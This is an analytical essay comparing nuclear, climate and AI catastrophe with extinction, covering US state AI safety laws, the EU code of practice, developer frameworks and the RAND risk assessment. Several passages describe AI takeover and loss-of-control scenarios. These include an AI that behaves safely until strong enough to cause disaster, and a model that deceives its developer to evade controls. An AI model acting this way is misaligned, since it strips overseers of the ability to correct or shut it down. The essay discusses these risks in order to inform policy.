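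*Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, which summarizes a 2024 report by Scouras, Ice and Proper of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a decline in government interest in nuclear winter and in funding for research on it. Longtermist priorities are unlikely to explain the decline, because defence ministries have never adopted them.

The US Congress did order a review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. It gives no death toll. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its task excluded radioactive fallout. It proposes four scenarios for other researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest has less than half as many warheads as Xia and colleagues' worst case. The committee also thinks countries would more likely use about half their arsenals than all of them, although some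 earlier studies assumed full use. It finds that uncertainty builds up at each step from the explosions to the famine and is greatest over how cities burn and how people behave.

Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the study's committee wants researchers to spend less time on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. This is good advice for anyone planning for the most likely wars, but it suits longtermists less well because the extreme cases probably account for most of the existential risk.

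A United Nations panel was still studying the effects of nuclear war in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). The panel's 21 experts will report to the General Assembly in 2027 on the physical and social effects, this time including radiation, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The UN's *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* describes the study as the first of its kind by the UN since 1988. One member, Tomonaga, told reporters that he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", as Jiji Press reported in *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. The panel has yet to establish that, and even the highest death estimates from Xia and colleagues and from Rodriguez leave billions of survivors.

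The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health reported in October 2026 that two of the 17 threats it studied, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction this century, though it considered both unlikely. The commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one close call every three years, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

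Anyone who cares about people alive today has a strong reason to want a better estimate of the death toll. On Bostrom's numbers, the toll matters mainly as evidence of whether the survivors would recover, so a funder guided only by those numbers might have left this research to others. But Open Philanthropy helped pay for Xia and colleagues' study.

### Food without sunlight

Resilient foods are foods that people could produce in large amounts after a catastrophe that blocked the sun or stopped industry. The world's grain stores would last only months, while a nuclear winter could last years. Seaweed is one such food because it grows quickly in cool, dim water. Factories, perhaps converted paper mills, could break down wood or straw into sugar, and bacteria fed on natural gas could make protein. Farmers could grow hardy crops such as potatoes where wheat or rice no longer grew, and grow other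 crops in simple greenhouses.

These methods would need advance planning, because nobody could design, build and test a new kind of food factory in the few months before food stores ran out. The engineer David Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) to do this research and make plans with governments before a disaster. The plans would also have to allow for broken infrastructure, because sugar factories need electricity. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down water and power systems far from the explosions.

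The case for this work doesn't need longtermism. Ord's 5% chance of nuclear war per century is about 0.5% per decade. Suppose such a war would starve 5 billion people, and $100 million of preparation would save 1% of them. The calculation for the decade is:

0.5% × 50 million = 250,000 expected lives

$100 million ÷ 250,000 = $400 per life

That is less than a tenth of the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life through the charities GiveWell recommends. The 1% is only a guess, but the preparation would still save lives at a lower cost than those charities if it saved 0.1% of the people who would otherwise starve.

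In a 2022 paper, Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and colleagues also argued for work on resilient foods on longtermist grounds, comparing it with work on AI safety. They modeled how likely a food catastrophe is, how much of humanity's long-run potential it would destroy, and how much of that loss preparation would avoid. Running the model many times with different inputs, they found about a 99% chance that the next dollar would do more for the long-run future if spent on resilient foods than on AI safety. For the next dollar after $100 million of spending, when the best opportunities would be gone, the chance was about 86%. They warned that errors in the model itself should greatly reduce confidence in these figures.

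The main difficulty is the middle quantity, because nobody has measured how much of humanity's potential a famine would destroy. In a 2021 paper on catastrophes that stop all industry, Denkenberger and colleagues based their estimate partly on a poll at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018. After a presentation, the audience estimated how much such a catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-run potential, first with current preparation and then with about $30 million of extra preparation. The paper's model used these answers directly.

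The gap between the two answers largely determines the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance of the catastrophe, and that $30 million spent on AI safety would reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Two groups of respondents could then give opposite advice:

| Average answers | Long-run risk that $30 million removes | Better use of $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 10% unprepared, 5% prepared | 1% × 5% = 0.05 points | Preparing for loss of industry |
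| Loss of 1% unprepared, 0.9% prepared | 1% × 0.1% = 0.001 points | AI safety |

The two rows differ by a factor of 50, and existing evidence isn't enough to determine which is closer to the truth. The conference attendees knew more than most people about existential risk, but they weren't experts on how societies rebuild, and they had just heard a talk about the problem they were rating.

In their 2021 paper, Denkenberger and colleagues checked the poll by running a second version of the model with one author's own estimates. For spending at the $30 million mark, the version with the poll gave about an 88% chance that preparing for a loss of industry was better than AI safety, while the other version gave about 50%. For the first dollars spent, both versions strongly favoured preparation. The model is therefore better evidence for doing some of this work than for spending tens of millions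 of dollars on it.

Longtermists have probably drawn more attention to how people would be fed after a catastrophe, since few others had worked on it. Open Philanthropy funded research on emergency foods at Penn State University, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives mainly to reduce existential risk, has supported ALLFED. If only present lives counted, resilient foods might deserve a much larger share of the money that now goes to AI safety. But without longtermism, they would probably have received even less than they have.

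### Climate change

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave climate change and nuclear war each about a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. In his later essay *The Precipice Revisited*, he thinks the risk from climate change has fallen, because projected emissions are lower and scientists have narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide. He thinks the risk from nuclear war has risen, partly because funding to prevent it has collapsed.

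80,000 Hours also considers climate change unlikely to cause extinction directly. In October 2024 it moved climate change out of its top group of problems and placed it alongside global health (*Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, 2024). A large part of its argument is that other problems are more neglected. It says in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that climate change receives over ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics, which it considers potentially more destructive.

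Torres finds this attitude alarming. The Current Affairs essay criticizes Tallinn for saying that climate change won't be an existential risk unless there is a runaway scenario, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. Torres agrees that a runaway scenario is unlikely, but lists what to expect without one, including lethal heatwaves, megadroughts, famines, mass migration and wars. Resilience's *earth vs futurism* (2022) attacks longtermism, although its writer has spent a career asking people to protect their descendants from climate breakdown.

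Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* tries to separate disagreements about values, facts and words. Tallinn's remark is about whether climate change could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Torres's list of harms doesn't contradict it, because people could suffer all of them and later recover. Torres's real objection is that donors who take "not existential" to mean "not urgent" can stop prioritizing famines that kill hundreds of millions of people, without anyone claiming that those deaths are unimportant.

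Some scientists also dispute the facts. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have badly neglected the worst cases, especially warming above 3°C. They call for more research on whether climate change could cause mass deaths, the collapse of societies or even extinction. They don't estimate how likely these outcomes are, but argue that nobody knows enough to dismiss them. This uncertainty makes a confident figure like 0.1% hard to defend, but it gives no reason to prefer 1% or 0.01%.

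Kemp and colleagues also consider how climate change could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. In one scenario with high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people could be living in extreme heat by 2070, compared with about 30 million now. The affected areas include two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. A drought that weakened either nuclear power's government could contribute to a nuclear war that no one would record as a climate disaster.

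Ord calls something that increases other existential risks a risk factor. He puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. If climate change raised that total by only a hundredth of its size, it would add:

16.7% × 1% ≈ 0.17 percentage points

This is more than his estimate for climate change as a direct cause, so the direct estimate could easily miss most of the danger. But nobody has measured the 1% either, and wars, recessions and bad governments are also risk factors. To compare work on them, donors would need to know how much an extra dollar reduces each. Another $10 million would hardly change global emissions, but it is about a third of what all philanthropists gave to nuclear security after MacArthur left.

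Longtermists also spend too little to have diverted much money from climate change. On Balwit's spending figures, even if every longtermist dollar had come out of climate philanthropy, it would have lost only 2–4% of its funding, and governments and companies spend far more on climate than philanthropists do. Effects on careers and public attention are harder to measure. An engineer who reads the 80,000 Hours list may choose to work on AI safety instead of batteries, but nobody has counted how many do.

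Climate change can also rank fairly low on measures that ignore extinction. The Lancet Commission compared threats by the years of healthy life people would lose by 2100, so it gave no weight to people living after that. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the malicious use of AI could lead to the loss of 10.4 billion healthy years, about the same as obesity. The AI figure is theoretical because no such event has happened on a global scale, while the obesity figure is based on much more data.

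*Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) reports that limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save 1.89 billion healthy years, somewhat more than the 1.5 billion that could be lost if international health aid collapsed. The climate figure is equivalent to 63 million early deaths, if each means the loss of 30 healthy years. It measures the difference between two levels of warming, not the total harm, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for AI and obesity. It also excludes harm after 2100, although the warming would last for many centuries. Someone who cares about future generations has more reason than the commission to count that later harm.

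## Harm thresholds and extinction in AI policy

A nuclear war or extreme climate change would almost certainly leave survivors, so people mostly dispute how well those survivors would recover. An AI disaster could leave survivors who cannot recover because the systems that harmed them are still running. This makes it harder to separate extinction from lesser disasters. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the problem by setting harm thresholds far below either extinction or mass catastrophe.

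### Why recovery is different for AI

Some AI disasters would resemble other catastrophes that leave survivors. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a pathogen that killed 2 billion people, the outbreak would eventually end. The other 6 billion would still have farms, libraries and power stations, and their chance of recovery would be about the same as after any other pandemic of that size.

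Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's intentions and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Such systems might kill everyone, or they might leave billions of people alive but control the armies, factories and computer networks, so that people no longer decide their own future. The population could grow back to 8 billion without humanity ever regaining its earlier prospects.

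The death toll would then be a poor guide to the long-run loss. Suppose a nuclear war and an AI takeover each kill 5 billion people and certainly leave survivors. If the chance of recovery is 98% after the war but only 10% after the takeover (an invented figure), the shares of the future lost in expectation are:

nuclear war: 1 − 0.98 = 2%

AI takeover: 1 − 0.10 = 90%

The takeover is 45 times worse for the long-run future, although the same number of people die in both cases. It would still destroy 90% of the future if nobody died.

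Time also helps survivors less if they face a hostile AI. Rodriguez estimates that a slow recovery from a collapse is almost as likely to succeed as a fast one, but the AI could use the extra years to repair itself, build more machines and watch for rebellion.

However, an early takeover could fail because AI systems need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which people supply for now. A system that killed most of the world's engineers might stop working a few years later, and the survivors would then face an ordinary recovery. A takeover is most likely to be permanent if robots can already run the economy without people.

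### The 2023 statement and the state laws

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to society, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did hundreds of researchers.

The statement gives no probability, proposes no policy and doesn't define extinction. It also compares an outcome with no survivors to two dangers that would probably leave many. People who disagree about Parfit's ranking could therefore all sign it, including someone who cares only about the 8 billion people now alive.

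California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, binds companies that develop "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses above $1 billion.

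The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced New York's own term for the harms it covered with California's "catastrophic risk" (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial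 Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Is loss of control named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes, as evading the control of the developer or user |
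| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, not counting lost share value | Yes, in the same words |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes, in the same words |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Yes, as one of four risks that providers must always assess |

None of the three state definitions mentions extinction. Fifty-one serious injuries and no deaths would be enough to meet the threshold, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as more than fifty deaths. The state laws call an incident "catastrophic" even if it has only 1/200 of the victims, or a tenth of the damage, of disasters that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered too small to be global catastrophes.

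Legislators don't seem to have derived the number 50 from any estimate of risk. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the threshold as more than 100 people. By September 2025, another Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50. Both thresholds are low enough to cover a massacre and negligible compared with the toll of a mass catastrophe.

The limits on which incidents count matter more than the size of the threshold. A model whose bad medical advice killed 1,000 people would probably pose no "catastrophic risk" under these laws, since it wouldn't have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government. If its lawful military use of AI helped start a nuclear war, the war could kill billions and still fall outside the definition.

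The single-incident rule also leaves a gap for gradual loss of control. Companies and governments might hand more decisions to AI systems over several decades, with no single event that kills anyone. This could be an existential catastrophe, but it would be hard to identify the incident that the definition requires. A sudden takeover that killed nobody would probably be covered, because the AI systems would seize far more than $1 billion of property.

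### What developers have to do

The threshold determines which risks a developer must write about, but doesn't directly restrict which models it may release. In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. Brookings estimates that this requirement applies to about five to eight companies.

Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents", which have much lower thresholds. If developers lose control of a model and it injures one person, they must report it. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. California allows 15 days to report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*,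 as amended, allows 72 hours, as does the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

These reporting rules serve people worried about extinction better than the 50-person threshold does. An AI system that was going to take over might first deceive its developer without harming anyone, and that could be the last good opportunity to stop it. The laws also cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a takeover could begin inside the company. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use, and their frameworks must address models that get around oversight.

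The penalties are small. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that. The violations are failing to publish documents, report incidents, tell the truth about risks or follow the company's own framework. Causing 50 deaths isn't itself a violation, and the maximum fine for a missing report is the same whether the model could have killed 60 people or 6 billion.

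The engrossed Illinois bill goes further in one respect. It would require an independent auditor to check each year, from 2028, whether a large developer has followed the law and its own framework. A developer could therefore pass with a weak framework.

Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first review is due by 1 January 2027, and the definition of catastrophic risk is not among those it must cover.

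### The European code

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" rather than a death toll, meaning a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how companies can meet the Act's requirements. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed the systemic-risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

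According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires providers to always assess four risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition doesn't require any deaths, so the code covers a bloodless takeover more clearly than the American laws do.

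The code also comes closer to the idea of existential catastrophe. In deciding whether a risk is systemic, providers consider whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse and whether it could set off further disasters. A war from which humanity never recovered would meet both descriptions, but so might a leak of millions of medical records, since nobody can make leaked records private again. The test for irreversible harm therefore does not distinguish a loss of privacy from the loss of humanity's future.

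The reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice concern events much smaller than human extinction. BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a deadline of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

### The companies' own thresholds

The laws and the code leave developers to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to require stronger protection. The largest companies had policies for this before any of the laws passed.

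| Policy | Harm it describes | How it covers loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Mainly through AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (first version, 2023) | Large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Names models that cause destruction by acting against their designers' intentions |
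| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Severe harm, with no number of deaths | Names models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules too. The figures in the table therefore show what each company meant by a catastrophe when it wrote that version of its policy.

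Even "thousands" of deaths is at least 40 times the threshold in the state laws. A company that prepared only for disasters of that size could overlook one that killed 200 people, so its California framework has to cover smaller harms than these policies describe. But thousands of deaths are still far fewer than a mass catastrophe would cause.

In practice, the companies base most decisions on tests of what a model can do, because they can't count a disaster's victims before it happens. OpenAI's framework has two main levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a model would be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

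OpenAI (2026) announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and began releasing it two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI could restrict access based on the model's ability to attack well-defended systems, without estimating how many people a cyberattack might kill or the chance that Astra would end humanity.

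Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). It strengthened its protections in May 2025, before it used these labels, because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026, its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

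The line between CB-1 and CB-2 is somewhat related to the ranking, because a novel pathogen is much more likely than a known one to kill billions. Doctors may have vaccines or treatments for a known pathogen, whereas a novel one could spread before anyone had a defence. But the company can apply the threshold without deciding whether a plague that kills everyone is a million times worse than one that kills 99%. It would test for the same knowledge and block the same requests whichever plague it feared. The ranking would matter more when the company decided how much to spend on blocking them, or whether to accept a small remaining risk.

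### Whether fifty deaths and billions should share a label

A death toll is easier to check than a risk of extinction. After a disaster, investigators can count the victims, and a court can consider whether an AI model contributed. Nobody could investigate human extinction afterwards, and experts' estimates of its probability differ so much that a company could find one to justify almost any decision.

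This advantage is smaller before a disaster happens. To decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, a developer has to predict whether it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That prediction also requires judgement, although tests of the model's cyber or biological skills provide some evidence.

A lower threshold may also win support from people who don't believe AI could end humanity. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, among SB 53's supporters, alongside groups that fear AI could go rogue. California's Senate approved the final bill 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York's Senate passed the RAISE amendment 58 to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) labels the Illinois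 bill "Broadly Bipartisan".

The votes don't show that the thresholds were the reason for this support. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the revised RAISE Act as narrower and less punitive than the version that passed in June 2025, and those changes could explain some of its popularity. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that also had a damage threshold. Legislators may mainly have wanted modest rules that affect only a few rich companies.

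The main objection is that one label covers harms of wildly different sizes. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of contributing to a cyberattack that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a plague that kills a billion. The expected deaths are:

cyberattack: 1% × 60 = 0.6

plague: 0.001% × 1 billion = 10,000

The second model is over 16,000 times worse, even if only people alive now count. Critics of longtermism therefore have as much reason as longtermists to object to labeling both models a "catastrophic risk". A company could spend most of its safety budget on the first model and still accurately describe both this way.

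The plague might not qualify, because the laws cover only "foreseeable and material" risks and a court could decide that a chance of 1 in 100,000 is too small to be material. On Bostrom's numbers, eliminating an extinction risk a thousand times smaller would still be worth as much as saving 100 million lives. The word "material" may therefore exclude more of the risks longtermists worry about than the threshold of 50 does.

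California, New York and Illinois let developers use several tiers of threshold, and the European code asks them to define and justify tiers and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. A developer could, for example, require board approval for anything that might kill more than 10 million people. But the American laws don't require separate tiers for different death tolls. A legislature could keep the 50-person threshold and add a duty to report separately on harms that are irreversible or could kill millions.

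A defender of the low threshold could answer that small disasters give warning of large ones. A model that escapes its developer's control and kills 60 people may have the same fault as one that could kill billions, so fixing that fault may prevent the larger disaster. This argument is plausible for many failures in testing and security, but it is weaker if a capable AI behaves safely until it is strong enough to cause a large disaster, because no small one would come first.

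When Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. He said governments had responded to each by building safeguards rather than banning the technology. Many of those safeguards came after fatal accidents. Governments could also add safeguards after an AI accident that kills 60 people, but nobody could add them after an extinction, or after a takeover that left people unable to change the rules.

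### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. This is a narrower version of Crary's charge about diverted attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the narrower claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

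Three preregistered online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, tested whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's immediate harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. They then said how much various AI risks worried them. If extinction warnings distract people, those who read the catastrophic headlines should have become less worried about immediate harms.

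Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made study participants more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about present ones. The participants were still much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risks.

This is good evidence against the idea that worry is a fixed quantity, so that people who fear extinction must care less about discrimination. The samples were large enough to make a big distraction effect unlikely. But reading a few headlines is very different from years of news coverage. Survey participants could also worry more about everything without giving anything up, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. The experiments don't show what legislators or donors would do after hearing the same warnings.

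State laws provide weak evidence about whether concern about catastrophes distracts legislators from present harms. Fisher Phillips notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, so the RAISE Act is unusual in concentrating on catastrophe. Concern about catastrophes clearly hasn't stopped states from working on present harms. To find out whether it has slowed them, a researcher could compare how many discrimination bills passed, and how much committee time those bills received, in similar states that did and didn't debate a law like SB 53.

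## Global catastrophic risk in legislation and government

The state AI laws apply one low threshold to one technology. Governments also compare dangers of every kind to decide which ones to plan for, and their categories for the worst outcomes differ widely. US law defines extinction risk, while the top level of the UK's severity scale starts at about a thousand deaths.

### The US Act of 2022

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The act, published on GovInfo, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Neither definition specifies a number of deaths.

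The Act's definition of "existential risk" is narrower than Bostrom's. The Act would class a permanent world tyranny or a permanent collapse of civilization as only a global catastrophe, the same category as a disaster from which civilization recovered in a few decades. But the narrower definition is easier to apply. Officials only have to judge whether a nuclear war, for example, could kill everyone, whereas Bostrom's definition would require them to predict what the survivors' descendants would do for centuries.

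The Senate bill behind the Act had slightly different wording. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarizes the bill's definition of global catastrophic risk as events that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilization. It is unclear why the Act omits "destroy", but the change probably makes little difference, since anything that destroyed civilization would also harm it significantly.

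Congress also changed who does the work, which may matter more. The Senate bill made the President responsible, with help from a committee drawn from several agencies. The Act gives the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose main business is disaster relief. They have these duties:

- Within a year, and every ten years after that, the Secretary must send Congress an assessment of both kinds of risk. It must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of possible threats (even very unlikely ones), and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years.
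- The Secretary must add an annex to each of the federal plans that coordinate agencies in an emergency. The annex must contain a strategy for protecting civilians after a "catastrophic incident".
- Within a year of the annex's addition, the head of FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy.
- The Secretary must recommend further action and new legal powers to Congress, and must report on the exercise within a year of it.

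The assessment covers extinction, but the strategy is for catastrophic incidents, which the Act defines by extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an affected area. According to GovInfo, planners must assume that such an incident has disabled several kinds of critical infrastructure, left state and local governments largely unable to function, and exceeded what the usual disaster laws can handle. They must also assume that the armed forces can't help much. The strategy has to explain how the government would meet people's basic needs, warn the public, increase supplies of essential goods and get help from allies.

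These are harsh assumptions, and a plan that worked under them could save millions of lives. But the plan is for helping survivors, so it would be no use after an extinction, and the section on the annex doesn't require anyone to prevent the disaster. An official could therefore carry out every planning duty in the Act without trying to stop the release of an engineered pathogen, although other laws and agencies deal with prevention.

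### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for the department. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024, ten months after the Act's deadline for the first report to Congress.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act mentions "emerging technologies" instead of AI, and Willis and colleagues took this to mean AI and synthetic biology. They reviewed published, unclassified research and asked the same questions about each hazard: how a catastrophe could unfold, what its effects would be, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change in the next decade, and how people could reduce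 it.

They considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They looked beyond deaths because an event that killed relatively few people could still destroy a society's ability to function. They also included harms that build up slowly, which the single-incident rule in the state AI laws excludes.

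Willis and colleagues rate deaths on a scale with four levels: millions or fewer, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, and billions or more. A war that killed 1 billion people and a plague that killed all 8 billion would both be at the top level. They deal with extinction in a separate diagram, which sorts events first by outcome (not catastrophic, catastrophic, collapse of civilization, or extinction) and then by whether humanity recovers.

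The study that the US government commissioned assigns high confidence to its conclusions that extinction would be permanent and that people can recover from lesser events. It assigns medium confidence to its conclusions about recovery from catastrophes, because history offers some examples, and low confidence to those about recovery from a collapse of civilization. Low confidence means that the best current understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low. The study therefore provides no estimate of the chance of recovery, which Parfit's ranking depends on.

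### Why the study has few probabilities

Congress asked for estimates of individual threats only where they were "reasonably feasible and credible", but attached no such condition to the estimate of total risk over 30 years. The RAND summary contains no estimate of total risk. Willis and colleagues explain that evidence is sparse for many of the hazards, and that the six hazards differ so much that comparing them mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed.

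| Hazard | What they report about likelihood | Trend over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Constant |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | One impact about every 10 million years | Constant or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of more than 4°C of warming | Rising |
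| Pandemic | Natural outbreaks will increase; little evidence on engineered ones | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Rising, but with little confidence |

Only the two natural hazards, supereruptions and asteroid impacts, have a usable rate. Over 30 years, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2%, and the chance of a 3 km asteroid hitting Earth is about 0.0003%. Ord's estimates of existential risk are highest for AI and engineered pandemics, but the study has almost no figures for calculating those risks.

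Their caution is reasonable, since a nuclear estimate that runs from negligible to 80% is too wide to guide spending. But a department with a fixed budget still has to prioritize some hazards over others. If it doesn't state its probabilities, it will rely on unstated ones that nobody outside can check. The cost-benefit approach that Shulman and Thornley recommend also needs at least rough probabilities.

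Willis and colleagues name extinction as a possible result of nuclear war and of the largest asteroid impacts. For AI, they mention people losing power over their own affairs. For climate change, they list death, disruption, damage to ecosystems and slower economic growth as the main consequences, but not extinction.

### How the study treats the ranking

Willis and colleagues discuss the dispute between longtermists and their critics directly, which is unusual for a document that a disaster agency commissioned. They present the expected-value argument for the ranking, with a figure of 80 trillion possible future people, and quote an objection from the political scientist Joseph Nye, who feared a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". They also report the complaint about diverted attention, including its narrower version about AI.

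Without taking sides, they look for measures that both sides could support, such as helping communities become healthier and better prepared, which would be useful in both ordinary and enormous disasters. They add that even an existential risk needn't be the only priority, because governments must also consider risks that fall mainly on vulnerable people.

This is close to Singer's advice to donors and has the same weakness: it doesn't help officials choose between measures that compete for the same money, such as a refuge and a stock of respirators.

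Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk has been rising overall and will probably keep rising. They attribute changes in the risk to technology, weak international coordination, stalled human development and interactions between hazards. For example, a severe pandemic could make war more likely and leave countries less able to deflect an asteroid.

Willis and colleagues recommend more research, more cooperation between countries, and plans for hazards "supported with adequate evidence". They think US agencies could start organizing responses now to better-understood hazards with regional effects, such as stronger hurricanes and small asteroids. Other hazards would first need new methods and stronger institutions. This is sensible advice for a relief agency, which can waste a great deal by planning for the wrong disaster. But it could postpone work on AI and engineered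 pathogens, where good evidence may arrive only after a catastrophe. Willis and colleagues partly guard against this by recommending strategies that would work reasonably well across many possible futures, so that planners don't have to wait for a reliable forecast.

### Whether the strategy exists

RAND's assessment was meant to be a foundation for the Act's other requirements. In October 2024, the strategy was still work for the future.

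The Act's timetable makes further delay easy. Congress set a date for the assessment but none for the annex. The exercise is due within a year of the annex, and the report on it within a year of the exercise, so neither deadline begins until the Secretary adds the annex.

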